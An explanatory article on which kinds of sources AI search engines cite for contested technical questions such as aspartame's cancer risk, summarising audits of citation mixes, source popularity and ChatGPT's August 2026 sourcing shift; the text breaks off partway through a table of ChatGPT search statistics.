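# Which sources AI search engines cite on contested technical questions

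## AI search engines and contested technical questions

An AI search engine searches the web for a user's question and writes an answer with links to the pages it presents as sources. The best-known examples are ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. A deep research agent works in the same way, but it runs many rounds of searching and writes a long report with citations. An AI search engine assembles one answer from a handful of pages that the user did not pick, unlike an ordinary search engine, which gives the user a ranked list of pages to pick from.

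AI search engines now handle a large part of everyday searching. Google reports more than 2 billion users of AI Overviews, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). In the paper's own test of 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, an overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume in November 2026 at one-fifth of Google's, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026).

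A contested technical question is a question of fact or method on which published evidence, experts or interested parties disagree. Two answers to such a question can each cite real pages accurately and still leave their readers with opposite beliefs, so an AI search engine's choice of sources matters more here than it does for many other questions.

### From a question to its citations

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses "Is aspartame linked to cancer?" as the lead example in ConflictingQA, a collection of disputed questions with web pages for each, some answering yes and others no. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener used in diet drinks and other products since the 1980s.

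The language model behind the search engine first turns the question into one or more searches, a step known as query rewriting. A question about aspartame may become "aspartame cancer classification" and "aspartame safe daily intake". The searches return candidate pages, which are all the pages the answer could draw on, cited or not. The model then receives text from candidate pages and writes the answer, and the engine attaches citations, which are links to the pages the answer presents as its sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted the cited sources in 2,848 answers from four engines and found averages of 7.3 to 14.7 per answer, depending on the engine.

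An AI search engine may fail to cite a good page because its search never returned the page or because its answer left the page out. From outside, the two cases look much the same. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined responses captured from four services in July 2026 and found no list of candidate pages wider than the list of cited ones. Google's AI Overviews expose a single list. The Perplexity and Gemini APIs return two, but every page in the first is also in the second. ChatGPT's web version exposed 1,481 search results, but only 5 of them were among the 604 pages its answers cited, so most of the cited pages must have come from somewhere else.

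### Sorting and comparing sources

Studies of citations usually sort the cited websites by type, such as government, academic, news, commercial or forum. A commercial source is a page from a business, other than a news organisation, that sells something or is funded by advertising. Some sites are hard to classify. Reuters sells its reporting but counts as news, while Medical News Today, a health site funded by advertising, counts as commercial even though its articles look like journalism. A trade association sells nothing itself but speaks for companies that do, so researchers have to decide which category it belongs in. *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (Li and Sinnamon, 2024), an early study that classified sources this way, used answers from June 2023 and separate labels for news, business and digital-media sites. Merging the last two would give a larger commercial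 share from the same data.

Primary research is the paper, dataset or official assessment in which a finding first appears. It can be found in more than one of these types of source. A government website, for example, may host an original assessment or a summary of someone else's.

Many publishers write with search engines in mind. Search engine optimisation (SEO) shapes pages so that ordinary search engines rank them higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), its newer counterpart, aims to get AI search engines to cite or mention a page. *User First Intelligence* (2026) credits the idea to Aggarwal and colleagues, who proposed it as a way to raise a source's visibility in generated answers. A company selling a product generally has more reason to spend money on GEO than a toxicology journal does.

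To compare the sources of two engines, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*User First Intelligence* cites a finding by Grossman and colleagues that, over 11,500 searches, the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average similarity below 0.2. Similarity here is the number of websites two lists share, divided by the number of different websites across both lists. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. If one engine cites the World Health Organization (WHO), Reuters, Medical News Today and a university, and another cites the WHO, Reuters, a trade body and a forum, they share two of six websites and score about 0.33, even though half of each list is the same. Two lists of ten that share three items score 3/17, or about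 0.18. The score doesn't measure quality, since two engines can cite excellent pages without having any in common.

### Four ways a question can be contested

Sometimes studies conflict. One observational study may find more cancer among heavy consumers of a sweetener while another finds no increase, and neither can fully rule out that heavy consumers differed from other people in some way nobody measured. A reader then needs the conflicting studies or, better, a review that weighs them.

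On other topics, the public disagrees even though experts largely agree. Li and Sinnamon devoted half of their audit to climate change and vaccination, where public knowledge and opinion vary widely. Their queries, drawn from popular Canadian searches, included "will climate change ever stop" and "vaccination in pregnancy". An answer that reflected the range of opinion on the open web would misrepresent the range of expert opinion.

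Money can also skew the supply of pages. When the WHO's reviewers announced their findings on aspartame in July 2023, the chewing-gum industry's trade association published a response time-stamped 6.30 p.m. on the 13th in Washington (12.30 a.m. on the 14th in Geneva). The response (ICGA, 2023) mentions two reviews, immediately turns to the favourable one and calls aspartame "one of the most thoroughly researched food ingredients in history". Its account of that review's conclusion is reasonably fair. The problem is more the volume of such pages, since an interested party can publish quickly, often and in plain language, and its pages may then fill the search results even if they are all accurate.

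Some disputes are partly about values. "Why vaccine mandates are unethical", another search in Li and Sinnamon's set, involves factual questions, such as how well a vaccine prevents infection, but no study can settle how much liberty a society should give up for how much protection.

### What the reviewers concluded about aspartame

The aspartame dispute is a hard case for a search engine because it involves conflicting studies, commercial interests and values. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, published a review of aspartame on 14 July 2023. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, published a separate review the same day. Their joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), gives both results.

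IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B), the third highest of its four levels. It found limited evidence of cancer in humans, specifically hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. The evidence from animals and on possible mechanisms was also limited.

JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake of aspartame at 0 to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In its *Re-evaluation of salt of aspartame-acesulfame (E 962) as food additive*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines an acceptable daily intake as the estimated amount a person can consume daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk to health. For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet soft drink may contain 200 or 300 milligrams, so this adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from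 other food.

The headlines "WHO agency calls sweetener a possible carcinogen" and "WHO committee finds sweetener safe within limits" would both have been accurate, because the agency, IARC, and the committee, JECFA, assess different things. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and grades the strength of the evidence for that. It does not estimate how likely cancer is at a given dose. JECFA assesses risk, the probability of harm under particular conditions and levels of exposure. Their views of the evidence were also fairly close. JECFA found the human evidence for a link "not convincing", and one of the standard grounds for Group 2B, IARC's category for possible carcinogens, is human evidence that is "limited, but not convincing".

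In September 2025 the campaign group foodwatch (2025) wrote to EFSA that the existing safety evaluation of aspartame rested on rather old and mostly industry-based evidence, and asked for a review of all the current science. A year later EFSA completed its review of a related sweetener, a salt that splits into aspartame and acesulfame K when swallowed, and found no safety concern for aspartame at the use levels currently reported. Several campaign groups rejected that opinion and demanded a preventive ban in the European Union, according to RTL's *L'aspartame sans risque pour la santé ?* (2026). The dispute is partly about facts, such as which studies count and who paid for them, but it is also about precaution, because toxicology alone cannot settle whether a possible carcinogen should stay on sale until somebody proves harm.

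### What good sourcing would mean

At a minimum, a cited page should support the claim it is cited for. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. They also found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent, so citing high-quality sources does not guarantee that an answer matches them.

The page should also be close to the original evidence. The two passages that Wan and colleagues print as opposing evidence on aspartame are both second-hand, one from Medical News Today for "yes" and one from Reuters for "no". In the first, an outside professor sees "strong evidence" of cancer from animal studies, evidence that IARC later rated as limited. The second dates from June 2023, before either review was out, and quotes two industry associations. A link to the joint press release would have avoided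 both problems. An official assessment is often a better link than a single original study, even though the study is closer to the evidence, because its result may differ from those of other studies.

Several links are stronger evidence than one only if the sources are independent. Ten websites that rewrite the same press release amount to one source. This overlap is easy to miss. The two passages on aspartame, for example, give opposite answers, but both discuss what is evidently the same French observational study of about 100,000 adults. Someone who counted them as one piece of evidence for each side would have counted that study twice.

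Lastly, an answer should give each position space in proportion to its evidence. This is the hardest test to apply because there is no agreed scale for deciding how much space a body of evidence warrants. The closest method is weight-of-evidence assessment, which EFSA describes as evaluating all the evidence relating to a decision by its strength and quality. An answer can rely on existing assessments of this kind.

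Giving each side equal space can fail this test, a fault known as false balance. An answer might have one paragraph drawn from pages that call aspartame a carcinogen, another of the same length from pages that call it safe, and a closing remark that experts are divided. Even if every sentence had a sound citation, the reader would think the odds were about even, when IARC found only limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer at all, and JECFA and EFSA both consider it safe within the daily limit. Counting pages does not help, since web pages are easy to publish. Wan and colleagues list ten web passages on whether bees are the most important pollinators.

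Leaving out the weaker position would not solve the problem, because an answer that cited only JECFA would hide a classification by a serious agency. A proportionate answer would explain that the main food-safety assessors find ordinary consumption safe, that the cancer agency finds weak evidence of a cancer risk, mainly for liver cancer, and that scientists at both WHO bodies asked for better studies. Giving each side closer to equal space may be fair on the separate question of a ban, since people who accept the same facts can still disagree about it.

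Readers could run many of these checks by opening the links, but few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They found that only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source, counting the first three links. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12%, and participants were still mostly satisfied with their answers. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, though some of the ChatGPT sessions involved no web search and so had no sources to open.

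The most recent evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, an experiment in which Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and hid the overviews from a random subset for two weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. When the overview was shown, 72% of these searches ended without a click to an outside website. Agarwal and Sen later wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches that showed an overview, people clicked a cited source roughly three times per hundred such searches.

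## Which kinds of source are cited

In a June 2023 audit, Li and Sinnamon ran 48 searches on Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week, twelve each on climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media. The 672 answers contained 3,448 citations to 355 websites. Business sites received 17.9% of these citations and academic publishers 3.0%.

Digital media, which includes WebMD, Healthline and Verywell Health, received another 11.7%, while universities and other educational institutions added only 2.6% to the research share. In total, commercial sources received roughly 30% and academic sources roughly 6%. Government sites received 16.5%, but Li and Sinnamon classified whole websites, so their count doesn't distinguish a health agency's risk assessment from its leaflets.

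The averages hide large differences between topics. In each cell below, the Bing Chat percentage comes first and the Perplexity percentage second.

| Source type | Climate change | Alternative energy | Vaccination | Trust in media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.5 / 4.6 | 40.0 / 43.6 | 2.3 / 10.7 | 15.4 / 25.7 |
| Digital media | 11.5 / 6.3 | 21.1 / 5.5 | 20.6 / 18.7 | 7.1 / 3.6 |
| News | 39.9 / 22.6 | 11.0 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 6.7 | 35.3 / 29.6 |
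| Government | 25.0 / 32.2 | 2.4 / 7.0 | 36.2 / 26.9 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| Academic publishers | 0.0 / 0.5 | 1.7 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 5.2 | 9.5 / 6.1 |

On climate change, AI search engines almost never cited academic publishers, despite the enormous research literature, and they rarely cited businesses. They mostly cited official or journalistic summaries of the science. The same was largely true for vaccination, though they also cited consumer health sites.

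Energy was the topic on which businesses dominated. Perplexity cited about 30 different energy companies. Li and Sinnamon had not meant the topic to be commercial and suspected that SEO, or possibly an early form of advertising, was responsible. The wording of the searches probably contributed. One search was "will renewable energy stocks go up", and for another, "alternative energy solutions", Perplexity frequently mentioned a company called Alternative Energy Solutions, Ltd. Each topic had only twelve searches, each repeated on seven days, so a few like these could change the energy figure substantially.

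### Larger audits since 2025

Later audits used thousands of questions, but few were contested technical ones. These audits usually compared AI search engines with ordinary search, which shows whether the mix of sources differs between the two but not what share of the sources is commercial.

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and collected Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and answers from its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. All three came with sources for 7,439 of the queries. For each of these queries, the researchers pooled the sources from all three, then tested which characteristics made an AI engine more or less likely than ordinary search to use a source. Both AI engines were less likely than ordinary search to use government, educational and popular sites, but they returned more from Google's own properties,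 particularly YouTube. The researchers found no general shift towards sites with security threats.

A thousand of the queries were debate questions. Some were at least partly technical, such as whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis or whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Others, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", were about values. The overviews shared more sources with Google's ordinary results on debate questions than on any other kind of query (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.24), while Gemini shared few (0.11). The overviews opened with a yes or a no in 33.4% of cases, compared with 5.6% for Gemini. The comparison of source types covers all the queries, including shopping and "near me" searches, so the shortage of government pages may not hold for debate questions.

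Gemini doesn't cite some journals because their websites block Google-Extended, a control that lets a website stop Google from using its content to train Gemini or support its answers. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited, and all 21 block Google-Extended. They include ScienceDirect, Wiley and Nature, as well as Reuters, STAT and Scientific American. A Gemini answer about sweeteners could not link to a paper on ScienceDirect, however good the paper is, and would have to link to an abstract or preprint hosted elsewhere, or to someone's summary.

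Google says that blocking this crawler does not affect what AI Overviews can access. The researchers were therefore surprised that the overviews cited the blocking sites less often than ordinary search did.

Access also affects which news outlets appear. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, describes AI tools that prioritise some outlets and pay for their content, use others for free, and exclude those that block the tools. In its analysis, ChatGPT drew on the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent more than on any other news source, and on GB News more than on the BBC.

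Evidence on credibility is weaker. Grossman and colleagues measured it with a separate set of queries asking what particular American politicians are known for, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Sources with questionable ratings made up 10.6% of the ordinary results, 11.4% of those in overviews and 15.0% of those in Gemini's answers. Only about half the sources had a rating, and the gap between overviews and ordinary search is less than one percentage point. The results may also not apply to technical subjects such as toxicology, because the queries were about members of Congress.

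Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, also found no gain in credibility from AI search. They ran 55,936 queries in mid-2025 through six AI search engines as well as Google and Bing, and scored the cited sites with the same ratings. Gemini scored lowest, partly because 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which has a middling score. Bing's ordinary results scored highest, mainly because they contained many links to cambridge.org and to bing.com itself. Because links to itself can raise a search engine's score, the score is a poor measure of how well it handles evidence. Only about 4% of the queries came from a collection of controversial questions, and the largest subject was arts and entertainment.

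In the same study, a sample of 10,000 pages from AI search engines had an average reading level of 14.6 years of schooling, compared with 18.2 for a sample of the same size from ordinary search. Journal articles are hard to read, so a preference for easier pages could lead AI search engines to cite them less often. But the reading levels of the two samples overlapped heavily, and the comparison doesn't show that the AI search engines chose pages because they were easier to read.

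Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish sites that only AI search engines cited from sites that only ordinary search returned. A .com address was the third most informative feature, and the category "business and economy" was the sixth. This may hint at a commercial tilt, but only weakly, because ScienceDirect also has a .com address.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct finding about company pages. In September 2025, the researchers sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems, then used a language model to sort the websites into categories that included company sites, encyclopaedias and science publishers. OpenAI's two systems, both versions of GPT-4o, relied heavily on company sites and encyclopaedias. They used social media and forums less, while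 those sources supplied up to 35% of the websites in the results from Google's ordinary search and some other systems.

It is unclear how far this applies to contested technical questions. The science queries came from a list of AI-related computing topics and included "what is discrete search", which has a textbook answer. Search was also optional for one of the two GPT-4o systems, which averaged only one link for every four answers, so its mix of sources is based on few links.

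For everyday factual questions, the best breakdown is by Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*. They took 11,000 real Google searches from a dataset collected around 2018, with a thousand on each of eleven topics, and found these shares of citations:

| Source type | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and reference | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
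| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Government and institutions | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |

These four groups cover only about two-fifths of the GPT model's citations and less than a third of the overviews'. Company product pages and journal articles would both fall in the remainder. The high share for news agrees with data from Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools. In that data, ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI tools do (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’*).

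The even share for government sites is harder to reconcile with Grossman and colleagues' finding that AI search cites fewer of them. One possible reason is that overviews appeared for only 57.8% of Huang and colleagues' queries, and much more often for history and business than for travel and technology. The averages for overviews and ordinary results therefore cover different mixes of queries. Grossman and colleagues compared the engines on the same queries, which is the safer method.

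Cited pages also differ in how much they contribute to an answer. Huang and colleagues split the answers to 1,100 queries per system into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how far each cited page supported them. They then compared each page with the average for all the sources in the same answer. Encyclopaedias scored above that average, by 2.2 percentage points for the GPT model and 5.0 for AI Overviews. Government pages scored below it, by 4.2 and 3.5 points, as did social media and forums in AI Overviews, by 22.1 points. Counting links may therefore overstate how much government pages contribute. However, the method used the best-matching passage from each page, which gives long pages more chances to match and may have favoured encyclopaedia articles.

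The audits by Huang and Kirsten reach OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for programmers, so they describe ChatGPT only approximately. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on a test in which the API matched the sites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages. Results about types of website should therefore apply to ChatGPT better than results about particular pages.

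None of these audits is a good guide to disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops, pesticides, fluoride or the risks of AI. Li and Sinnamon's four topics include none of them, and the larger audits combine their debate questions with all their other questions when they compare types of source. A pesticide question might bring up regulators, as vaccination did, or manufacturers, as alternative energy brought up energy companies. The share of business sources differed between vaccination and alternative energy by a factor of four on Perplexity and seventeen on Bing Chat.

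### Popular compared with what?

Researchers often report that AI search engines cite less popular websites than Google's ordinary search does. They usually measure popularity with Tranco, a ranking of websites by traffic. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the thousand most popular sites supplied 52.7% of first-place results in ordinary search, 40.0% of the first sources in overviews and 32.6% of those in Gemini's answers. Across all sources, these sites' share was only 1.3 percentage points higher in ordinary search than in overviews.

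ChatGPT doesn't fit the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the sites it cited had a median popularity rank of 713, slightly more popular than Google's 746. Perplexity (1,362) and Google's AI Mode (1,809), a conversational version of its search, cited sites that were less popular than Google's but more popular than Bing's (2,412). Whether AI search seems to favor obscure sites therefore depends partly on which ordinary search engine it is compared with.

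Whether an AI system's sources are more popular than Google's also depends on the statistic used. Kirsten and colleagues found that 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most visited, compared with 81% for the GPT-4o system in which the model determined whether to search. But among the sites in the top million, the GPT-4o system's were typically more popular, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352 for Google's.

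Some of the less popular sites come from outside Google's top search results. On average, 53% of the websites cited in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred.

All these comparisons use ordinary search as the baseline. To test whether an AI search engine favours popular sites, researchers would have to compare the pages it cites with the pages it retrieved, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 50% of the results on Google's first page come from well-known sites. The AI search engine runs narrower searches, so only 20% of the pages it retrieves come from such sites, but 35% of the pages it cites do. It cites a smaller share of well-known sites than Google shows, even though it favours them when choosing among the pages it retrieved.

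Some indirect evidence suggests this kind of picking. Zhang and colleagues found that when an AI search engine and an ordinary one returned the same site, the site ranked first in the ordinary results more often than in any other position, in 23.3% of cases on Bing and 14.5% on Google. If these sites were spread evenly across the ten results on a page, about 10% would be in each position.

A site's popularity is a poor indicator of its quality or of whether it is commercial. WebMD has far more visitors than a typical toxicology journal. A move away from popular sites could mean more citations of specialist research or more citations of small company blogs, and we can't tell which from traffic rankings alone.

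### What studies of shopping and brands measure

Companies that help brands appear in AI answers publish much of the recent data on citations. These companies tend to sort pages by who controls them. "Owned" pages belong to the brand, while "earned" media is coverage the brand neither owns nor pays for. Aleyda Solis, an SEO consultant who studied 15 brands in software, online retail and finance, counts a website as owned if the brand under study or one of its subsidiaries controls it.

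Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, found that the top sources for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were news stories or content from outsiders. Axios (2025) says these outsiders include "journalists, influencers, customers, or the general public", so this category of independent coverage could include both a Reuters investigation and a customer's complaint.

This appears to conflict with Kirsten and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's systems leaned on company sites, but both could be true of the same set of links. Take an answer about the safety of a sweetener with these ten sources:

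| Cited source | Number | Does the sweetener's maker own it? | Is it commercial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sweetener's maker | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Companies selling rival sweeteners | 2 | No | Yes |
| Health sites funded by advertising | 3 | No | Yes |
| Newspaper | 1 | No | No |
| Non-profit discussion forum | 1 | No | No |
| Food-safety regulator | 1 | No | No |
| Toxicology journal | 1 | No | No |

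Sites outside the maker's control received 90% of the citations, but commercial sources received 60% and research or official assessments received 20%. A headline such as "earned media dominates" therefore doesn't show whether research is being crowded out, because earned media includes rivals' blog posts as well as journal articles.

Even with better categories, shopping studies would be a poor guide to technical disputes. The manufacturer's page is usually the primary source for a phone's dimensions or price, and there is little peer-reviewed work on the best payroll software, so an engine that cites companies on such questions omits little research. But there is a lot of research on the safety of food additives, and their manufacturers have an interest in the answer.

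The sources ChatGPT cites most often on health questions are very different from the results of a search for payroll software. *Institution or Platform*, by BrightEdge, a company that sells search-marketing software, covers American health prompts it tracked in the week of 23 August 2026. ChatGPT cited nih.gov, the site of the US National Institutes of Health, in 43% of them, followed by medlineplus.gov (33%), the Mayo Clinic (27%), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (18%) and the Cleveland Clinic (17%). All five are government or hospital sites, but a top-five list doesn't show how many of the remaining citations went to company pages.

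BrightEdge's *YMYL Authority* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any other site on health, which fits Grossman and colleagues' finding about Google's own sites. But in Semrush's data, AI Overviews favour medical reference sites. These findings can both be right if YouTube is the most-cited single site but medical reference sites get more citations as a group.

### ChatGPT's changes in August 2026

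In October 2026, government health, research and regulator sites rose in the ranking of the sites ChatGPT cites most in the United States, while explainers fell, according to *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). The data came from Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools. The rise can be consistent with the finding by Grossman and colleagues that AI search engines cite fewer government pages. They compared two Google products with Google's ordinary results in December 2025, whereas Ahrefs compared ChatGPT's citations with its own recent ones. ChatGPT could cite regulators more than it used to and still cite them less than ordinary search does.

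Ahrefs' own page, Ong (2026), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, describes the method. The company tracks ChatGPT's answers to a broad set of US queries on all topics and ranks sites by their share of citations. The percentages are shares of the citations that the top sources received, so Wikipedia's leading 10.1% would be lower if the calculation included every website. The ranking does not measure disputed questions separately. Ahrefs replaces the table each month, so the October changes are hard to check afterwards.

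The movement may have begun on 8 August 2026. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026), from another company that tracks brands in AI answers, compared the week before that date with five days after it. The number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The share of its searches limited to a single named website with the "site:" command rose from 0.2% to 18%.

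Institutional sites gained from the change, but brands' own pages gained more. After adjusting for growth in total citations, Searchable found that institutional sites had 1.35 times their former share and brands' own pages had 1.80 times theirs. Editorial sites fell to 0.40 of their former share, review platforms to 0.31 and forums to 0.21. *The Direct Line* (2026), by a third vendor, Brandlight, describes a similar shift. Between 9 and 16 August, the share of ChatGPT's citations that went to third-party pages fell by 2 to 19 percentage points in five industries, and pages published by the brand or a competitor replaced them.

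The phrase "primary sources" covers both regulators and companies. If ChatGPT now goes more directly to whoever issued the information, it would cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a drug and the seller on a software product. On a contested technical question, such as one about a pesticide, it could cite the regulator's assessment, the manufacturer's safety page or both. The vendors' data centre on brands, so they can't be used to determine which is more common.

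The shift towards official sources helps readers who want an assessment itself instead of an article about it, but it did not clearly extend to research papers. Searchable's figures for individual websites count the pages ChatGPT listed as consulted, whether or not it cited them. On that measure, the FDA's share rose to 5.5 times its former level and the National Institutes of Health's to 1.2 times, while ScienceDirect's fell to 0.68 times. ArXiv, the main server for research preprints in physics and computer science, also declined in mid-August.

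Searchable cautions that ChatGPT may have started to disclose more of the searching it had always done, which would raise the figures for consulted pages without any change in behaviour. This wouldn't affect the citation figures because they come from the text of the answers.

A forum can quickly lose most of its share of citations. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% between mid-July and 7 August to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August, according to figures from the tracking company Promptwatch reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch called the size of the drop provisional. Searchable found that ChatGPT's searches mentioning Reddit fell by only 25%, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. That looks more like a loss of access than a judgement about quality, but Lawfare notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows the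 reason for certain.

Semrush recorded an earlier shift in September 2025, when ChatGPT's citations of both Reddit and Wikipedia dropped sharply. Smaller changes are constant. Nine of the fifty sites in Ahrefs' November 2026 table were new that month. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both rounds, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Any audit's percentages describe the weeks when its data were collected, and studies of ChatGPT from before August 2026 may be out of date.

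Many answers cite no sources. ChatGPT answered most questions from logged-out free users without searching, according to Southern's report on the Ahrefs data. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, 82% of answers from xAI's Grok and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Citation counts leave these answers out, though a reader with a technical question may well receive one.

### Commercial pages and search-optimised pages

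People who complain that AI search engines cite commercial content often mean content written to rank in search engines, which is a different but overlapping category. A public hospital may edit its pages to rank well on Google, while a chemical company may publish a safety data sheet without optimising it for search. A rule against commercial publishers would remove the data sheet and keep the hospital page, and a rule against search-optimised content might do the reverse.

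The audits described above mostly record who runs a website, not how its pages are written. Li and Sinnamon suggested that SEO explained the many energy companies in their data, but they inferred this from the fact that companies publish blogs to rank higher and did not measure it.

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of the pages. Pages from AI search engines used slightly more of the tags that label the parts of a page (an average of 7 against 6) and had slightly deeper structures (16 levels against 15). An SEO specialist might improve these features, but any well-built government website has them too.

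Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, studied "best of" lists in which a company ranks the products in its own field and puts its own first. It examined more than 2 million citations from November 2025 to February 2026 and found that ChatGPT's citations of such lists fell by 30% from December to January. This suggests that ChatGPT can quickly start citing a format less, regardless of who owns the page. The finding has little bearing on most technical disputes, however, because they are rarely the subject of ranked lists.

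Ahrefs' *67% of ChatGPT’s Top 1,000 Citations Are Off-Limits to Marketers* found that almost a third of the thousand pages ChatGPT cited most had no visibility in ordinary search results, so ranking well on Google can't fully explain what ChatGPT cites. It also found that reference sites, which marketers cannot easily influence, dominated the list. But the most-cited pages are by definition the ones that answer common questions, and a narrow technical dispute may have no reference article to compete with a company's blog.

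To separate the two properties, an audit would have to label each cited page once for who publishes it and how they make money, and again for signs of optimisation, such as affiliate links, a "best of" format or a new date on an old text. The researchers would also have to label the candidate pages in the same way, because a high share of optimised pages among the citations might only mean that the search had returned little else.

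## How a question turns into searches and citations

A chatbot decides whether to search the web before it writes any searches. For a long time outsiders could see little more than the finished answer, but several studies from 2026 also use records of the searches, taken from users' chat histories, the data ChatGPT sends to the browser and developers' APIs.

### Whether to search at all

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to search in two ways. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who donated 171,264 conversations from chat histories exported under European data-protection law. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts through the APIs to one model from each of the four developers. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude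 Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts from ChatGPT conversations so that half had originally triggered a search. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of exchanges and Claude in under 3%. Claude's share was the lowest of the four chatbots, although it had searched most in the API test. People bring different questions to different chatbots, and the donated conversations include some from when chatbots searched less.

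The differences on identical prompts could come from the model or from its system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's message. To separate the two, Amani and colleagues took the search instructions from leaked system prompts of three OpenAI models and gave each model the others' instructions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts then led to a search.

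| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Each column uses one set of instructions, and each row uses one model. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, the number ranges from 140 to 478, depending on the model. Changing a model's instructions changes the number much less, by about 30 for two of the models. But o4-mini searched a quarter less often under GPT-5.3-chat's instructions than under its own. All three models are OpenAI's, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between GPT and Claude comes from instructions.

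In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health prompts led to a search much less often than travel prompts did. ChatGPT may therefore be more likely to answer a question about aspartame than one about hotels without searching, and answers written without a search usually cite no sources.

Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy score but slightly lowered Claude's. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, its answers scored 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. Claude's answers scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. A language model assigned these scores, and they are rough. In a check on 30 answers, only 67% of its scores were within one point of the human score.

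### Writing the searches

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that the ChatGPT website sends to the browser while it writes an answer, including the searches, the pages they returned and the pages the answer cited. They covered four settings between March and July 2026: three "Instant" modes, which answer quickly, and one "Thinking" mode, which reasons for longer. The questions came from a public collection of real users' queries, half in English and half in Chinese.

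| Average per answer | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| Rounds of searching | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Main candidate pages | 39 | 19 | 23 | 74 |
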